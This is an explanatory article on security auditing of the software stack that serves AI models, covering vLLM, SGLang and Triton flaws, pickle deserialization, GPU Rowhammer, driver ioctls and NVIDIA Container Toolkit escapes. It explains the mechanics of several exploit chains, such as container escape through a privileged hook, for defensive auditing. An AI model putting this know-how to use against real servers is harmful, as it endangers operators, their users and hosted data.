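# Security auditing of the firmware, drivers and runtimes that serve AI models

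## The software beneath a served AI model

Security auditing of inference software is the search for security flaws in the programs that run trained AI models for their users. A trained model is mostly a file of weights, the numbers set during training, and needs a stack of ordinary software to run it. That software loads the weights into the memory of a GPU (a processor that does many calculations at once), accepts requests, starts the calculations and sends back the answers. Some of it has full control of the machine, and some has no published source code. A flaw in one layer can expose the model, its users or the host computer.

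Most published audits concern NVIDIA's GPUs. A chat request to a Linux server with a few of these GPUs passes through each software layer in turn.

### The path of a chat request

The request first reaches the serving framework, the program that batches requests and runs the model. vLLM, an open-source serving framework, divides this work among several processes, which its *Architecture Overview* describes. An API server process takes the HTTP request, loads any images or audio that came with it, and cuts the text into tokens, the numbered word pieces the model works on. It hands the request to an engine core process, which manages the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for each conversation, and decides which requests advance at each step. One worker process per GPU loads the weights and runs the model. A server that spreads one model over four GPUs therefore runs one API server,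 one engine core and four workers, or six processes in total.

The programs that serve a model run as ordinary processes, with the rights of the account that started them. Operators usually put them in a container, which separates them from the rest of the host, and the container toolkit gives that container access to the GPU. The serving framework is the first code to process data from outsiders. Anyone who gained control of one of its workers could copy the weights and read the conversations in progress without exploiting a flaw in the lower layers.

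The worker uses the GPU by calling the runtime, a set of libraries that allocate GPU memory and launch GPU code. On NVIDIA hardware, the runtime is CUDA. The user-mode driver runs beneath CUDA, in the same process and with the same ordinary privileges, and turns each CUDA call into hardware commands. Both are closed source, and when NVIDIA first published source code for its kernel driver in May 2022, it said the user-mode parts would stay closed and ship as prebuilt binaries.

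CUDA's mathematical libraries do the model's arithmetic, so compromising them mainly threatens the correctness of its outputs. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) altered a single branch instruction in the copy of one such library, cuBLAS, in GPU memory. The accuracy of the models they tested fell from as much as 80% to 0%. The weights did not change, so an operator who checked only the weights would have found nothing wrong.

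In *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026) traced how commands reach the GPU. The user-mode driver writes a batch of commands into a buffer and adds an entry with its address and length to a ring-shaped queue. It then advances the queue's counter and writes to the "doorbell", a GPU register that the program can access directly. The GPU fetches the batch and starts work. None of these steps enters the operating system's kernel, its fully privileged core. The kernel driver sets up the memory mappings beforehand.

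An auditor cannot tell from the kernel driver's source which commands the closed user-mode driver sends, and sampling memory at intervals misses some of them. Yan and colleagues changed the open kernel driver so that every doorbell write paused the program long enough for them to read the new commands. Reading the doorbell back from the GPU returned only zeros, so they put a page of ordinary memory in its place, read the value there and forwarded it to the GPU. They were studying performance, but the method would work equally well for a security audit.

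The kernel driver is the part of the operating system that controls the GPU for ordinary programs, and it runs with full privilege. Programs reach it through memory-mapping requests and through ioctls, system calls that carry device-specific commands to a driver. The driver allocates GPU memory and keeps processes apart by building page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical addresses. A flaw in the driver can give an ordinary program control of the whole machine.

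NVIDIA supplies its kernel driver in a proprietary and an open version, both built from the same source. The installer uses the open version by default, and Blackwell and later GPUs work only with that version. The closed user-mode parts are the same with either version.

The open driver's source also leaves out much of what happens on the device. According to an older NVIDIA driver README, the open modules depend on the GPU System Processor (GSP), a processor inside the GPU that first appeared in the Turing generation. Hackaday's *NVIDIA Releases Drivers With Openness Flavor* (2022) pointed out that on NVIDIA cards, a closed binary running on the GSP provides many features that AMD's and Intel's drivers implement in the Linux kernel. An auditor can therefore read the code that sends a request to the GSP and still not know how the GSP handles it.

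That binary is firmware, software that runs on a device's own small processors. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed its role in NVIDIA's H100 from patents, a white paper and intercepted traffic between the driver and the device. At start-up, the kernel driver sends the GSP's software to the GPU, where a separate security processor checks NVIDIA's signatures before launching it. The GSP then manages the GPU's resources. The paper left some questions open, including which security processor sets up the GPU's protected mode, because an NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents differ on this point. Firmware at this level has about as much control over the device as the kernel driver, so a flaw in it puts all the weights and user data in GPU memory at risk, and host software has few ways to detect the problem.

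When the chip finishes a batch of commands, it writes an agreed value to an agreed memory location. The waiting program continues once it reads that value. The result returns to the engine core, and the API server converts the new token to text and sends it to the client. The cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

| Layer | Who writes it | Privilege | Source code | Main stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
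| Serving framework (vLLM) | Open-source project | Ordinary program | Open | Users' data, weights, availability |
| CUDA runtime and user-mode driver | NVIDIA | Ordinary program | Closed | Correctness of outputs, data in the process |
| Kernel driver | NVIDIA | Full operating-system privilege | Open or proprietary version | Control of the host, separation of processes |
| GPU firmware | NVIDIA | Control of the whole device | Closed | All data on the GPU |

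Lin and colleagues started with only the right to run a CUDA program on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. They corrupted the GPU's page tables using Rowhammer, an effect in which very frequent access to one row of memory flips bits in neighbouring rows. This let them read cryptographic keys and the weights of a language model, then corrupt the kernel driver's data on the host to gain full administrative control. The driver did not check that certain data written by the GPU was valid. The result applies to a GPU with memory error correction switched off, and Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rent out such cards in that state by default. Switching error correction on reduces speed by up to 10% and available memory by 6%.

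### AMD and the cloud providers' own chips

An auditor of an AMD server can read most of the path that NVIDIA closes at the runtime. AMD publishes its data-centre GPU driver as open-source software, and Phoronix's *AMD Says They'll Be Open-Sourcing More Of Their GPU Software Stack* described the company's user-level software, ROCm, as rather open too, with firmware as the main exception. In 2024 AMD released a 54-page description of its scheduler firmware after complaints from the start-up Tiny Corp, according to Phoronix's *AMD Publishes Micro Engine Scheduler "MES" Firmware Documentation*. There are fewer published audits than this openness might suggest. Much of the public record consists of short notices such as AMD (2026), which in May listed flaws in power management firmware and in a driver on AMD's secure processor. These notices give the component, the effect and a score, but little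 about how anyone found the flaw. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are harder still to study because customers mostly rent them inside the owner's data centres. Researchers can test what the rented machine exposes but can seldom get a card of their own to examine, and little audit work has been published on either chip.

### Who else is on the machine

On a single-tenant machine, one customer has the whole server, so there is no other customer to spy on. The boundary between an ordinary program and the operating system still matters. For example, Lin and colleagues' Rowhammer attack gained full control of the host without a second tenant.

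On a shared GPU, several customers' programs use one card under the same kernel driver. The simplest way to share the card is time-slicing, in which the programs take turns. Kubernetes, a system that distributes containers over machines, can present one physical GPU as four replicas, but NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* warns that there is "no memory or fault-isolation between replicas". Each process still has its own page tables, which normally prevent it from addressing another's memory, but no hardware partition protects that memory if this separation fails. Page tables also do not help when the driver hands out memory that still holds old data. AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* describes a case in which insufficient clearing of GPU memory allowed a malicious process to read values left by another. Microsoft generally advises against time-slicing for production work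 with strict service guarantees.

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature, which older cards lack, avoids some of this by dividing the card in hardware into smaller instances, each with its own memory and protection from faults in the others.

With virtual GPUs, each customer has a virtual machine running a complete guest operating system with its own driver. A manager program on the hypervisor, the software that hosts the virtual machines, divides the physical card. According to NVIDIA's *Overview* of its virtual GPU product, each virtual GPU has a fixed share of memory that stays reserved until the operator deletes that virtual GPU. Virtual GPUs may also take turns on the chip, and NVIDIA promises strong memory and fault isolation when they do, so the word "time-slicing" alone is little guide to how well a provider separates tenants.

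The stronger separation that virtual machines provide depends on more code. In May 2026, the public vulnerability database GCVE (2026) listed a flaw in the firmware of AMD's Instinct GPUs. The firmware did not clean up register resources that virtual machines share, so an administrator in one virtual machine could access another's register resources. AMD fixed the flaw in a later release of its virtualisation software.

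### Terms for flaws and their severity

NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *vulnerability* as a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. AMD's Linux driver had a simple one. When a program asked it to clear graphics memory under certain conditions, the driver could use an internal reference without checking that it was valid, which could crash the system. SecurityWeek's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* reported that AMD credited two researchers from the firm SecMate with the discovery. Repairs can arrive unevenly. Owners of the Instinct MI210 had a corrected driver on 15 July 2026, while AMD told owners of some Radeon PRO cards to contact their representative, according to AMD's *Linux GPU Driver NULL Pointer Dereference*.

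Many of the worst vulnerabilities are memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it may use, or uses memory it has already freed. For example, AMD's host driver for dividing a GPU among virtual machines had a flaw in its handling of a diagnostic ioctl. According to GCVE (2026), the code could write out of bounds, which gave a local user a way to escalate their privileges. *CuFuzz* (2026), a study of automated testing for CUDA programs, also reports out-of-bounds writes in GPU code and buffer overflows in the parts that run on the CPU.

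A trust boundary is a line in a system across which data must be checked because the two sides have different privileges. vLLM had a component that passed cached data between servers. Its developers meant it for a private network and assumed that a setting confined it there. But PyTorch, the machine-learning library underneath, opened the connection more widely by default, so the running program did not enforce the intended boundary. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* records that a remote attacker could send harmful data and take control of the server.

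NIST defines a system's *attack surface* as the points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Operators can easily underestimate it. For example, an operator can require a key for vLLM's main chat interface, but the key protects only certain web paths. vLLM's *Security* guide warns that the same server can accept, without a key, commands that pause generation or update the model's weights. The guide recommends placing the server behind a proxy that allows requests only to the paths users need.

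The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and code that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold. NIST's entry for the term explicitly includes firmware. Confidential computing, for example, is a mode that shields a customer's data from the owner of the machine. In NVIDIA's version, as Gu and colleagues describe it, the TCB includes the customer's protected virtual machine, because it holds the data before the GPU does and can configure the GPU. The TCB excludes the connection between CPU and GPU, so the data must be encrypted when it crosses. It also includes the GPU's closed firmware, so the customer has to trust code that outsiders cannot read.

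A CVE is the public identifier of a known vulnerability, such as CVE-2026-43603 for the AMD driver crash. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) let authorised organisations, which can include vendors, assign these identifiers. AMD assigned the identifiers for the two AMD virtualisation flaws above. A comparison of vendors by number of CVEs therefore partly reflects how much each one looks for and discloses vulnerabilities.

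CVSS is a severity scale from 0 to 10. NVD, the US vulnerability database, calls scores from 7.0 to 8.9 high and those from 9.0 critical. The ratings behind each score are worth reading because they can differ from what the flaw's title suggests. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026) gives 7.5 to a vLLM flaw that an attacker could reach over the network without an account. Its title is about data exposure, but the ratings record only a loss of availability, with no effect on confidentiality or integrity. Scores can also depend on the version of the scale. AMD (2025) scored one leak of leftover data in its secure processor at 2.8 under version 3.1 and 2.0 under version 4.0.

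### How an audit differs from other checks

A security audit is a deliberate search for flaws in a stated version of a component, with a stated scope and method. Gu and colleagues, for example, name the GPU model, firmware version and two driver releases they tested. They assume an attacker who controls the host and can tamper with traffic to the GPU, and they exclude denial of service. Their findings therefore do not cover later drivers or attacks that only stop the service.

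The word "audit" has an older meaning in compliance work. The *Appendix C Glossary of Terms* describes an audit as an independent examination of records and activities to judge whether controls are adequate and staff follow policy. Such an audit can establish, for instance, that an operator installs driver updates within 30 days, but it cannot find an unreported flaw in the driver.

According to NIST's *penetration testing* entry, assessors in such a test try to defeat a system's security features, usually under specific constraints. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* lists time, resources and skills among those constraints. Testers who got into a model server through a web path that required no key would have shown that the system is open to attack, and might never look at the kernel driver. An auditor of the driver would examine its ioctl handlers even if no outside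 route to them was known.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. The company sets the rewards and researchers choose where to look, so a lack of reports may only mean that few people tried. Rewards can also be small relative to the work. Lin and colleagues reported their attack to NVIDIA in November 2025, and later to Google, Amazon's cloud division and Microsoft. Google paid them 600 dollars, and NVIDIA said it might update its existing notice on Rowhammer.

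## Serving frameworks that receive requests from outside

An auditor of a serving framework begins by listing everything an outsider can send it. vLLM and SGLang, another open-source serving framework, accept prompts, links to images or videos, administrative commands, and messages from other servers when an operator spreads one model over several machines. SGLang can also load small add-on weight files, called adapters, while it runs. Some inputs arrive indirectly, such as a crash record that an engineer opens later. Security researchers call each of these entry points a source.

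The auditor then follows each source through the code to see whether it reaches a sink, an operation that is dangerous when an attacker controls its input. Typical sinks are functions that rebuild program objects from raw bytes, memory allocations whose size depends on the request, and decoders written in C. The auditor can also trace backward from the sinks, which is often quicker because a pattern search can list the potentially dangerous calls in a large codebase within minutes. Many of those calls turn out to be harmless, since a call matters only if an attacker's data can reach it without passing an adequate check. The auditor has to establish that by reading the code or running it. A useful finding also states which feature must be on and which port must be open for the attack to work, and whether the attacker must log in.

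After confirming a flaw, the auditor looks for the same mistake elsewhere in that project and in related ones. This is called variant analysis, and it works because developers repeat mistakes and copy each other's code. It finds only variants of known mistakes, so a clean result is weak evidence that other kinds of flaw are absent.

### Pickle in ShadowMQ and SGLang

Python programs often exchange data in pickle, a built-in format that can store almost any Python object. A pickle contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and those instructions can name any function for Python to call. Whoever writes the pickle therefore chooses what the receiving program runs. The call happens during loading, so checking the resulting object is too late. Python's documentation warns against loading pickles from untrusted sources.

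In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack received network messages through a function in the ZeroMQ messaging library that unpickles whatever arrives. The connection required no login. Meta replaced pickle with JSON, which carries only data. The researchers then found the same pattern in other inference servers, including vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server.

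Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, published in November 2025, traced the repeated flaw to copied code. The vulnerable file in SGLang opened with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had borrowed from both projects. Modular fixed the flaw by switching to msgpack, another data-only format. NVIDIA added a keyed check (HMAC) to each message, so that only senders with the secret key could get one accepted. Microsoft's research framework Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable when Oligo published, and SGLang had made only incomplete fixes. An auditor who read only one of these codebases could have found the flaw but would have had no reason to suspect the copies.

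The vLLM flaw affected only the old engine, and only when it ran one model across several hosts. Oligo Security lists the flaw as fixed because a new engine without it had become the default. In a notice reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), the developers called a repair of the old engine "fairly invasive", decided not to make one, and told users to keep affected deployments on a secure network. An operator who switched the old engine back on still had the flaw in every release up to 0.9.2.

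In February 2026, Igor Stepansky of Orca Security, a cloud security company, audited SGLang and traced a path from the network to pickle. SGLang's server for generating images and video also starts a broker, a background task that accepts jobs over ZeroMQ. The broker listened on every network interface of the machine, and the code ignored SGLang's setting for restricting the address. The broker passed each message to pickle without checking who had sent it. The surrounding code caught errors only after the pickle had run.

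Stepansky found the same sequence in a second component, which passes data between a model's encoder and its scheduler when they run separately. Different developers maintained the two components, so a fix to one would not necessarily have reached the other. Christopher Cullen of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US body that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, found a third case in a script that replays crash records. An attacker would have to get a doctored file into the crash folder or persuade an engineer to open one, so this flaw scored 7.8, while the other two scored 9.8.

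Those two 9.8 scores apply only when the feature is on and the port is reachable. A default SGLang server that handles only text exposes neither component. Orca counted more than 20 pickle calls in the codebase but considered some less urgent than others. It gave lower priority, for example, to a client that still used pickle to reach the scheduler, because the client connected to an internal endpoint.

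Cullen drafted a patch that made the broker listen only on the local machine by default and tried msgpack before falling back to pickle. Orca judged the first change to be the effective one, since any message that failed to parse as msgpack still reached pickle. SGLang's maintainers did not reply to either party before the flaws became public on 12 March, so Orca's report lists no fix. CERT/CC revised its notice on 7 April to record that version 0.5.10 addresses all three flaws.

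Other researchers soon found similar flaws elsewhere in SGLang. In May, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) described a scheduler socket in the image and video server that also unpickled incoming messages, and an optional feature that loaded data with dill, a Python library that rebuilds objects much as pickle does. In mid-July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported the same fault in a backup component. The maintainers had begun moving the code to msgpack by then, but a setting that kept pickle for internal messages was still on by default.

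Six more flaws followed on 30 July. One was in a filter that SGLang's developers had put in front of pickle to block dangerous functions by name. CERT/CC reported that the list was incomplete and that an attacker could get around it. Such a blocklist is fragile because an attacker needs only one dangerous function in Python or its libraries that the developers forgot to list. Replacing pickle with a data-only format removes the problem.

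Across the four notices, eight of the thirteen SGLang flaws came from loading pickle or dill data. A complete search for such loading in February would probably have found most of those eight at once. Some of the other five needed a different kind of review. For example, a server information page returned API keys when the operator had configured only the administrator's key.

### A video decoder inside vLLM

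A chat request to vLLM can contain a link to a video. vLLM downloads the video and passes it to OpenCV, an image and video library. OpenCV then passes it to its bundled copy of FFmpeg, a collection of media decoders. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), the bundled copy had a memory-safety error in its decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format that can also store video frames.

Such a frame may consist of one plane of brightness values and two smaller planes of colour values. Each colour plane has half the width and half the height, so it needs a quarter of the memory. The file can also contain a table identifying each plane. The decoder followed that table without checking that each plane fitted the memory set aside for it, so a file could make it write the brightness values into a colour buffer. The overflow is three quarters of the frame's pixel count. For a frame of 150 by 64 pixels,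 the decoder would write 9,600 bytes into a 2,400-byte buffer and overwrite the next 7,200 bytes with data from the file.

An attacker who overwrites memory this way still has to know where the program's code and data are in memory. Operating systems make that hard by loading parts of a program at random addresses, a defence called address space layout randomisation. vLLM weakened this defence because, when it could not read an image, it sent the client the image library's error message, which included a memory address. That address cut the number of possible layouts from about four billion to about eight. Together, the leaked address and the memory overwrite let a stranger run commands on the server.

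The attack worked only on vLLM servers that served a video model and ran a version from 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1. vLLM requires no login by default, and setting an API key did not prevent the attack because one route processed the request before checking the key. According to OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk*, vLLM's developers fixed the two flaws by removing addresses from error messages and moving to a corrected version of OpenCV.

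A review of vLLM's own code could have caught the address in the error message, though a reviewer might well have ranked it as minor. It could not have found the overflow, because vLLM's source calls OpenCV but contains nothing about JPEG 2000. A list of vLLM's Python packages would include OpenCV but could easily omit the FFmpeg copy inside it. An auditor would have to unpack the installed package, identify the versions of the libraries inside, and check them for known flaws. The public record can also mislead, because NVD classifies *CVE-2026-22778* as sensitive information written to a log file, which describes the leak but not the decoder's out-of-bounds write.

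Links in requests can reach other sinks as well. One of the July flaws in SGLang also began with a media link, this time to an image. The server fetched any address the client supplied, which let outsiders read local files and contact internal services. Both projects treated links as harmless data, although following a link makes the server act on the client's behalf.

### Two audits of Triton

Triton, NVIDIA's open-source inference server, has a core written in C++, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, so using a wrong size can corrupt it. Two teams audited Triton in 2025 and found different flaws. NVIDIA released fixes for both sets of flaws on 4 August, in version 25.07.

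*Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes how a new engineer at the security firm, practising on an open-source project of their choice, ran Semgrep over Triton with publicly available rules. Semgrep, a tool that searches source code for risky patterns, flagged several uses of a function that reserves memory on the stack, a small area that holds a program's working data. Triton reserved an amount proportional to the number of pieces in which a request was stored.

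The tool's finding first looked theoretical, because a normal request arrives in one piece. The engineer then drew on knowledge of HTTP to find a way for an outsider to reach the flaw, using chunked transfer, a standard way of sending a web request in many parts without announcing its total length. The HTTP standard sets no limit on the number of parts, so a client could send enough tiny ones to push the reservation beyond the end of the stack. About 3 MB of data was enough to crash a server in its default configuration.

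The same few lines appeared in the handlers for eight kinds of request, including ordinary inference. Authentication was optional for most of these routes and off by default. At least one of the bugs was more than five years old, so other people had presumably read the code many times without noticing it. NVIDIA moved the allocation to the heap, the larger memory area for data of varying size, and made the server return an error when memory runs out. It also added tests to stop the pattern from returning.

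Both resulting CVEs received a score of 9.8 on the assumption that an attacker could take over the server completely, but the published evidence shows only a crash. The engineer built a program that tried many request layouts and recorded each failure, and found no way to run code. Trail of Bits argues that takeover is still realistic and cites the other team's work on Triton, but that work used different flaws. An operator could reasonably have patched at once because of the crash alone.

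The other team, from the cloud security company Wiz, examined the part of Triton that runs models written in Python. It uses two processes that exchange data through shared memory, a region both can open if they know its name. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes two mistakes that were serious in combination. A very large request could trigger an error message that contained the region's full name. Triton also lets clients name a shared memory region for faster transfers, and it did not check whether that region belonged to the client. An outsider could therefore register the server's private region, then read and write it through ordinary requests. Because the region held control data, the team concluded that an attacker could take over the server.

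No step in this chain would match a rule for unsafe memory functions. Each step used a documented feature in a valid way, and the fault was a missing ownership check. To find it, a reviewer would have had to notice that only the secrecy of its name protected the region, then ask who could learn the name. The Wiz audit, in turn, did not report the stack flaw in the web server. Each team's findings depended on its method and scope, so neither report alone is good evidence that the remaining code was sound.

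Wiz reported its chain on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA fixed it in August with version 25.07. In September, NVIDIA disclosed another flaw, which let an attacker who identified the Python backend's shared memory region corrupt it. Wiz's *CVE-2025-23329* lists every version before 25.08 as affected, so the first fix had closed one route to the region but left at least one other open.

### The monitoring program beside the model

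An audit of the serving framework can also miss programs that run next to it. NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter publishes the temperature, memory use, errors and other measurements of a server's GPUs on a web page for monitoring systems to collect. According to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, Michael Katchinskiy and colleagues at the security company Lava scanned the internet four times between March and May 2026 and found more than 2,000 servers that exposed this page without requiring a login. These servers reported over 12,000 distinct GPUs, worth an estimated 100 million dollars, at nearly 300 organisations. The United States hosted 44% of the GPUs.

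About a quarter of them also served the profiling pages that come with Go, the language the exporter is written in. Developers use these pages to find out why a program is slow. Some of the pages keep a request open for as long as the caller asks, and every open request uses memory. A stranger who opened enough requests could exhaust the exporter's memory and crash it, and operators would then be unable to monitor their GPUs. The load could also slow a model on the same host.

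Katchinskiy's team first assumed that operators had turned the profiling pages on by mistake. The researchers then ran NVIDIA's official container without changing anything and found that the pages were on by default. NVIDIA therefore had to fix the product, because warning a few hundred operators would have left every new installation with the same fault. NVIDIA rated the flaw 8.2.

Aqua Security's *300000 Prometheus servers and exporters exposed to DoS attacks* had already described the same problem with Go's profiling pages in Prometheus, a widely used monitoring system, and its exporters. Variant analysis across monitoring tools could have led an auditor to NVIDIA's exporter. Even a thorough review of vLLM or Triton could not have, because the exporter is a separate program with its own port.

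NVIDIA turned the profiling pages off by default in version 4.8.2, released on 7 May 2026. NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Release Notes* list the change between updates to health metrics and Kubernetes support, and don't describe it as a security fix. NVIDIA published the security bulletin on 28 July, nearly twelve weeks later, so until then operators who chose updates by reading the notes had little reason to hurry. Operators who cannot update can put the exporter behind a firewall or make it listen only on a private address.

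### The assumption of a trusted network

Developers of these tools often answer that the vulnerable interfaces were never meant for the public internet. vLLM's *Security* guide describes all traffic between the servers of one deployment as insecure by default and tells operators to isolate them on their own network. AMD's Device Metrics Exporter accepted connections on every address, and in installations from the Debian package, a remote attacker without an account could use it to change a GPU's configuration. AMD acknowledged the flaw but argued that firewalls and other controls in modern data centres greatly reduce the practical risk.

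This division of labour is sensible for traffic between servers. A firewall in front of the internal ports would have kept outsiders away from the SGLang broker and hidden the exporters that Lava counted. It would not have helped with the vLLM video flaw or the Triton crash, because both can be triggered through ordinary requests for the model's output, which the server has to accept from its users.

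The exposure figures show that many operators do not isolate these interfaces, so it is unsafe to assume that a firewall is always there. Lava's count is more reliable than Oligo Security's, because each exporter reported the model and unique identifier of its GPUs. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to production inference servers. But many kinds of programs use ZeroMQ, and a scan that recognises the library's greeting cannot identify the program behind it, so the number of vulnerable AI servers is unknown. Neither company knew how many installations were properly shielded, so the share left exposed cannot be calculated from these figures. Neither count covers AMD's exporter.

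Sometimes the software broke the isolation that its developers expected, so an operator could follow the configuration instructions and still expose the server. SGLang ignored its own address setting. The PyTorch default that exposed vLLM's cache-passing component had the same effect, and three parties reported it independently. According to OSV, PyTorch's developers considered the behaviour intentional, so vLLM had to add a workaround in version 0.8.5. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-30202* describes another vLLM socket that was open on all interfaces and let anyone with network access read internal request data.

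Published accounts of an attack can disagree about a server's default network settings. CERT/CC reported that SGLang's scheduler socket listens on all interfaces by default, but *Three RCEs in SGLang*, by Antiproof, the group that found the flaw, lists that setting among the conditions an attacker needs. An operator has to check which addresses the running program listens on.

A private network also gives little protection once an attacker is inside it. In the vLLM flaw that the developers left in the old engine, the secondary servers unpickled whatever the primary server sent them. An attacker who took over the primary could therefore take over all the rest, even though the flaw was hard to reach from the internet.

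Responsibility for the exposure is often split between supplier, cloud provider and customer. Lava found 71 publicly accessible copies of DCGM Exporter at the GPU cloud provider Voltage Park, which confirmed that customers had deployed all of them. Yakir Kadkoda, Lava's technology chief, told Cybernews (*Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline*) that customers often do not know what they are inheriting or exposing. Trend Micro found that several organisations had left the interfaces of Riva, NVIDIA's speech service, open without authentication, partly because of two flaws in the product.

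## The boundary between a customer's workload and the host machine

A container is a group of ordinary processes that Linux gives their own view of files, network and other processes. These processes share the host's kernel and make all their system calls to it, so a flaw in that kernel can let a customer escape to the host. Operators reduce the risk by blocking the system calls and hiding the devices that a customer does not need.

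CUDA reaches the kernel driver through device files, special files that represent hardware, such as /dev/nvidia0 for the first GPU. A customer's container must include these files to run a model on a GPU, so the customer's own code can open them as easily as CUDA can. Auditors build their list of targets from the device files that customer code can open. Jenkins (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, began a review of Android phone drivers by searching each phone's file system for device files that a program without special rights could open. The search was slow because the drivers and their permissions differed from phone to phone. The list is short in a GPU container because the operator adds little beyond the GPU's own files.

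The first privileged code to handle a customer's input is the toolkit that puts the GPU's device files into the container, and the next is the driver behind those files. Providers that divide a GPU among virtual machines also depend on the virtual GPU manager.

### The toolkit that prepares the container

Wiz's researchers started with NVIDIA's kernel modules and tools, to find out whether customers who share a GPU could reach each other's models and prompts. According to Wiz, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit offered so many possible ways out of a container that they put the GPU work aside to study the toolkit instead.

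When a container starts, the open-source toolkit adds a hook, a small program that runs at a fixed point during start-up. The hook runs on the host and places the GPU's device files and libraries among the container's files. According to Wiz, not all the restrictions that will later confine the container are in force when the hook runs. The hook also handles files from the container's image (the package from which it starts), which a customer may have built.

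The researchers found their first flaw, CVE-2024-0132, after listing the mounts in a running container. A mount makes a file or folder appear at a second place in the file system. They wanted to understand some of these mounts, and used the debug log and then the source code to find the function responsible. For backward compatibility, the toolkit searched one folder of the image for CUDA libraries, recorded their paths, checked that the paths stayed inside the container, and later mounted the files one by one.

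The developers had assumed that the folder would not change between the check and the last mount. In a specially prepared image, the toolkit's own first mount changed what the second path pointed to, which is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The toolkit also never checked that the entries were ordinary files, so it could mount the host's whole file system inside the container. The host's files were read-only there, but that limit does not apply to the channels through which host services accept commands, and Wiz used one of those services to take full control of the host.

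NVIDIA gave CVE-2024-0132 a severity score of 9.0. According to The Stack's *Critical NVIDIA container bug is an old school risk to AI workloads*, NVIDIA released a fix in version 1.16.2 of its Container Toolkit on 25 September 2024, 26 days after Wiz reported the flaw. The fix was incomplete, so operators who installed it were still exposed. NVIDIA's security team noticed this, and Wiz therefore withheld the technical details until version 1.17.4 closed the remaining hole, CVE-2025-23359. Trend Micro also judged the September fix incomplete, according to The Hacker News' *Incomplete Patch in NVIDIA Toolkit Leaves CVE-2024-0132 Open to Container Escapes* (2025).

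According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0132*, the flaw is in the toolkit's default configuration. It did not affect operators who used the Container Device Interface (CDI), a newer way to tell container software which devices to add, because CDI bypasses the faulty code.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes the next flaw, CVE-2025-23266, which did affect CDI. Wiz reported it at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025, and it also scored 9.0. It again involved CUDA's compatibility libraries, which the toolkit now handled through a different type of hook. Linux programs receive environment variables, which are named text settings, from whatever starts them. The older type of hook ran with a clean set. The newer type inherits variables from the customer's image unless the developer specifies others, and NVIDIA's developers had not done so. One standard variable makes a program load an extra library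 when it starts, so an image could use it to run its own code in the privileged hook. Wiz demonstrated this with a three-line build file.

The fix was also small. Kidbomb's blog post *NVIDIA Container Escape CVE 2025-23266 (aka NVIDIAEscape)* compares the container settings before and after it. In the fixed version, the hook has an explicit list of environment variables containing only one debugging option, so it inherits none from the image. To find the flaw, a reviewer had to know that the two types of hook treat the environment differently, which kidbomb needed a second article to explain.

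The flaw affects versions up to 1.17.7, but before 1.17.5 it existed only in CDI mode. It reached the toolkit's older mode just after the release that finally fixed the 2024 flaw. Operators who used CDI were safe from the 2024 flaw but exposed to this one for longer.

The toolkit had another time-of-check flaw in 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists versions up to 1.19.0 as vulnerable and 1.19.1 as fixed, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a score of 8.5. Neither entry identifies the operation at fault, so they don't show whether a search for variants of the 2024 flaw would have found this one. The toolkit's source is public, so someone could find out by comparing versions 1.19.0 and 1.19.1.

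Wiz tried CVE-2024-0132 on what it called all the major AI platforms and reported that every one was susceptible. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (pretalx, 2025), a conference abstract, names Azure, DigitalOcean and Replicate. On some platforms the researchers could reach other customers' data and credentials. The same flaw led to completely different results at Replicate and DigitalOcean, which suggests that much depended on the protections each provider had put around the container.

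The flaw also affected gVisor, Google's sandbox, which places a substitute kernel between a container and the host. It filters requests from the customer's program, but in this attack the toolkit carried out the harmful actions from the host's side. The last step of Wiz's attack needed changes to work with gVisor on some Linux distributions. Wiz recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, for any service with several customers.

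A firewall gives little protection against these flaws, though it would have shielded many of the serving-framework interfaces. Wiz advises operators to ignore internet exposure when deciding which hosts to update first, and to start with those that run images from outside.

### Reading the kernel driver's source

Even without bugs, NVIDIA's container toolkit gives the customer's code access to the GPU's device files. Kernel modules, whose source code NVIDIA has published since 2022, handle calls to these files. The two most important here are nvidia.ko, the main driver, and nvidia-uvm.ko, which gives the CPU and GPU a common range of memory addresses. Quarkslab, a security company, notes that ordinary users can call most of their ioctls. NVIDIA intends these calls for its own closed libraries, but the published code includes header files that define the commands and the layout of their data.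 An outsider can use these files to write a program that calls the driver directly in ways CUDA never would.

Quarkslab did this by hand, whereas a driver fuzzer would generate the calls automatically. The company focused on memory allocation and management and found two bugs.

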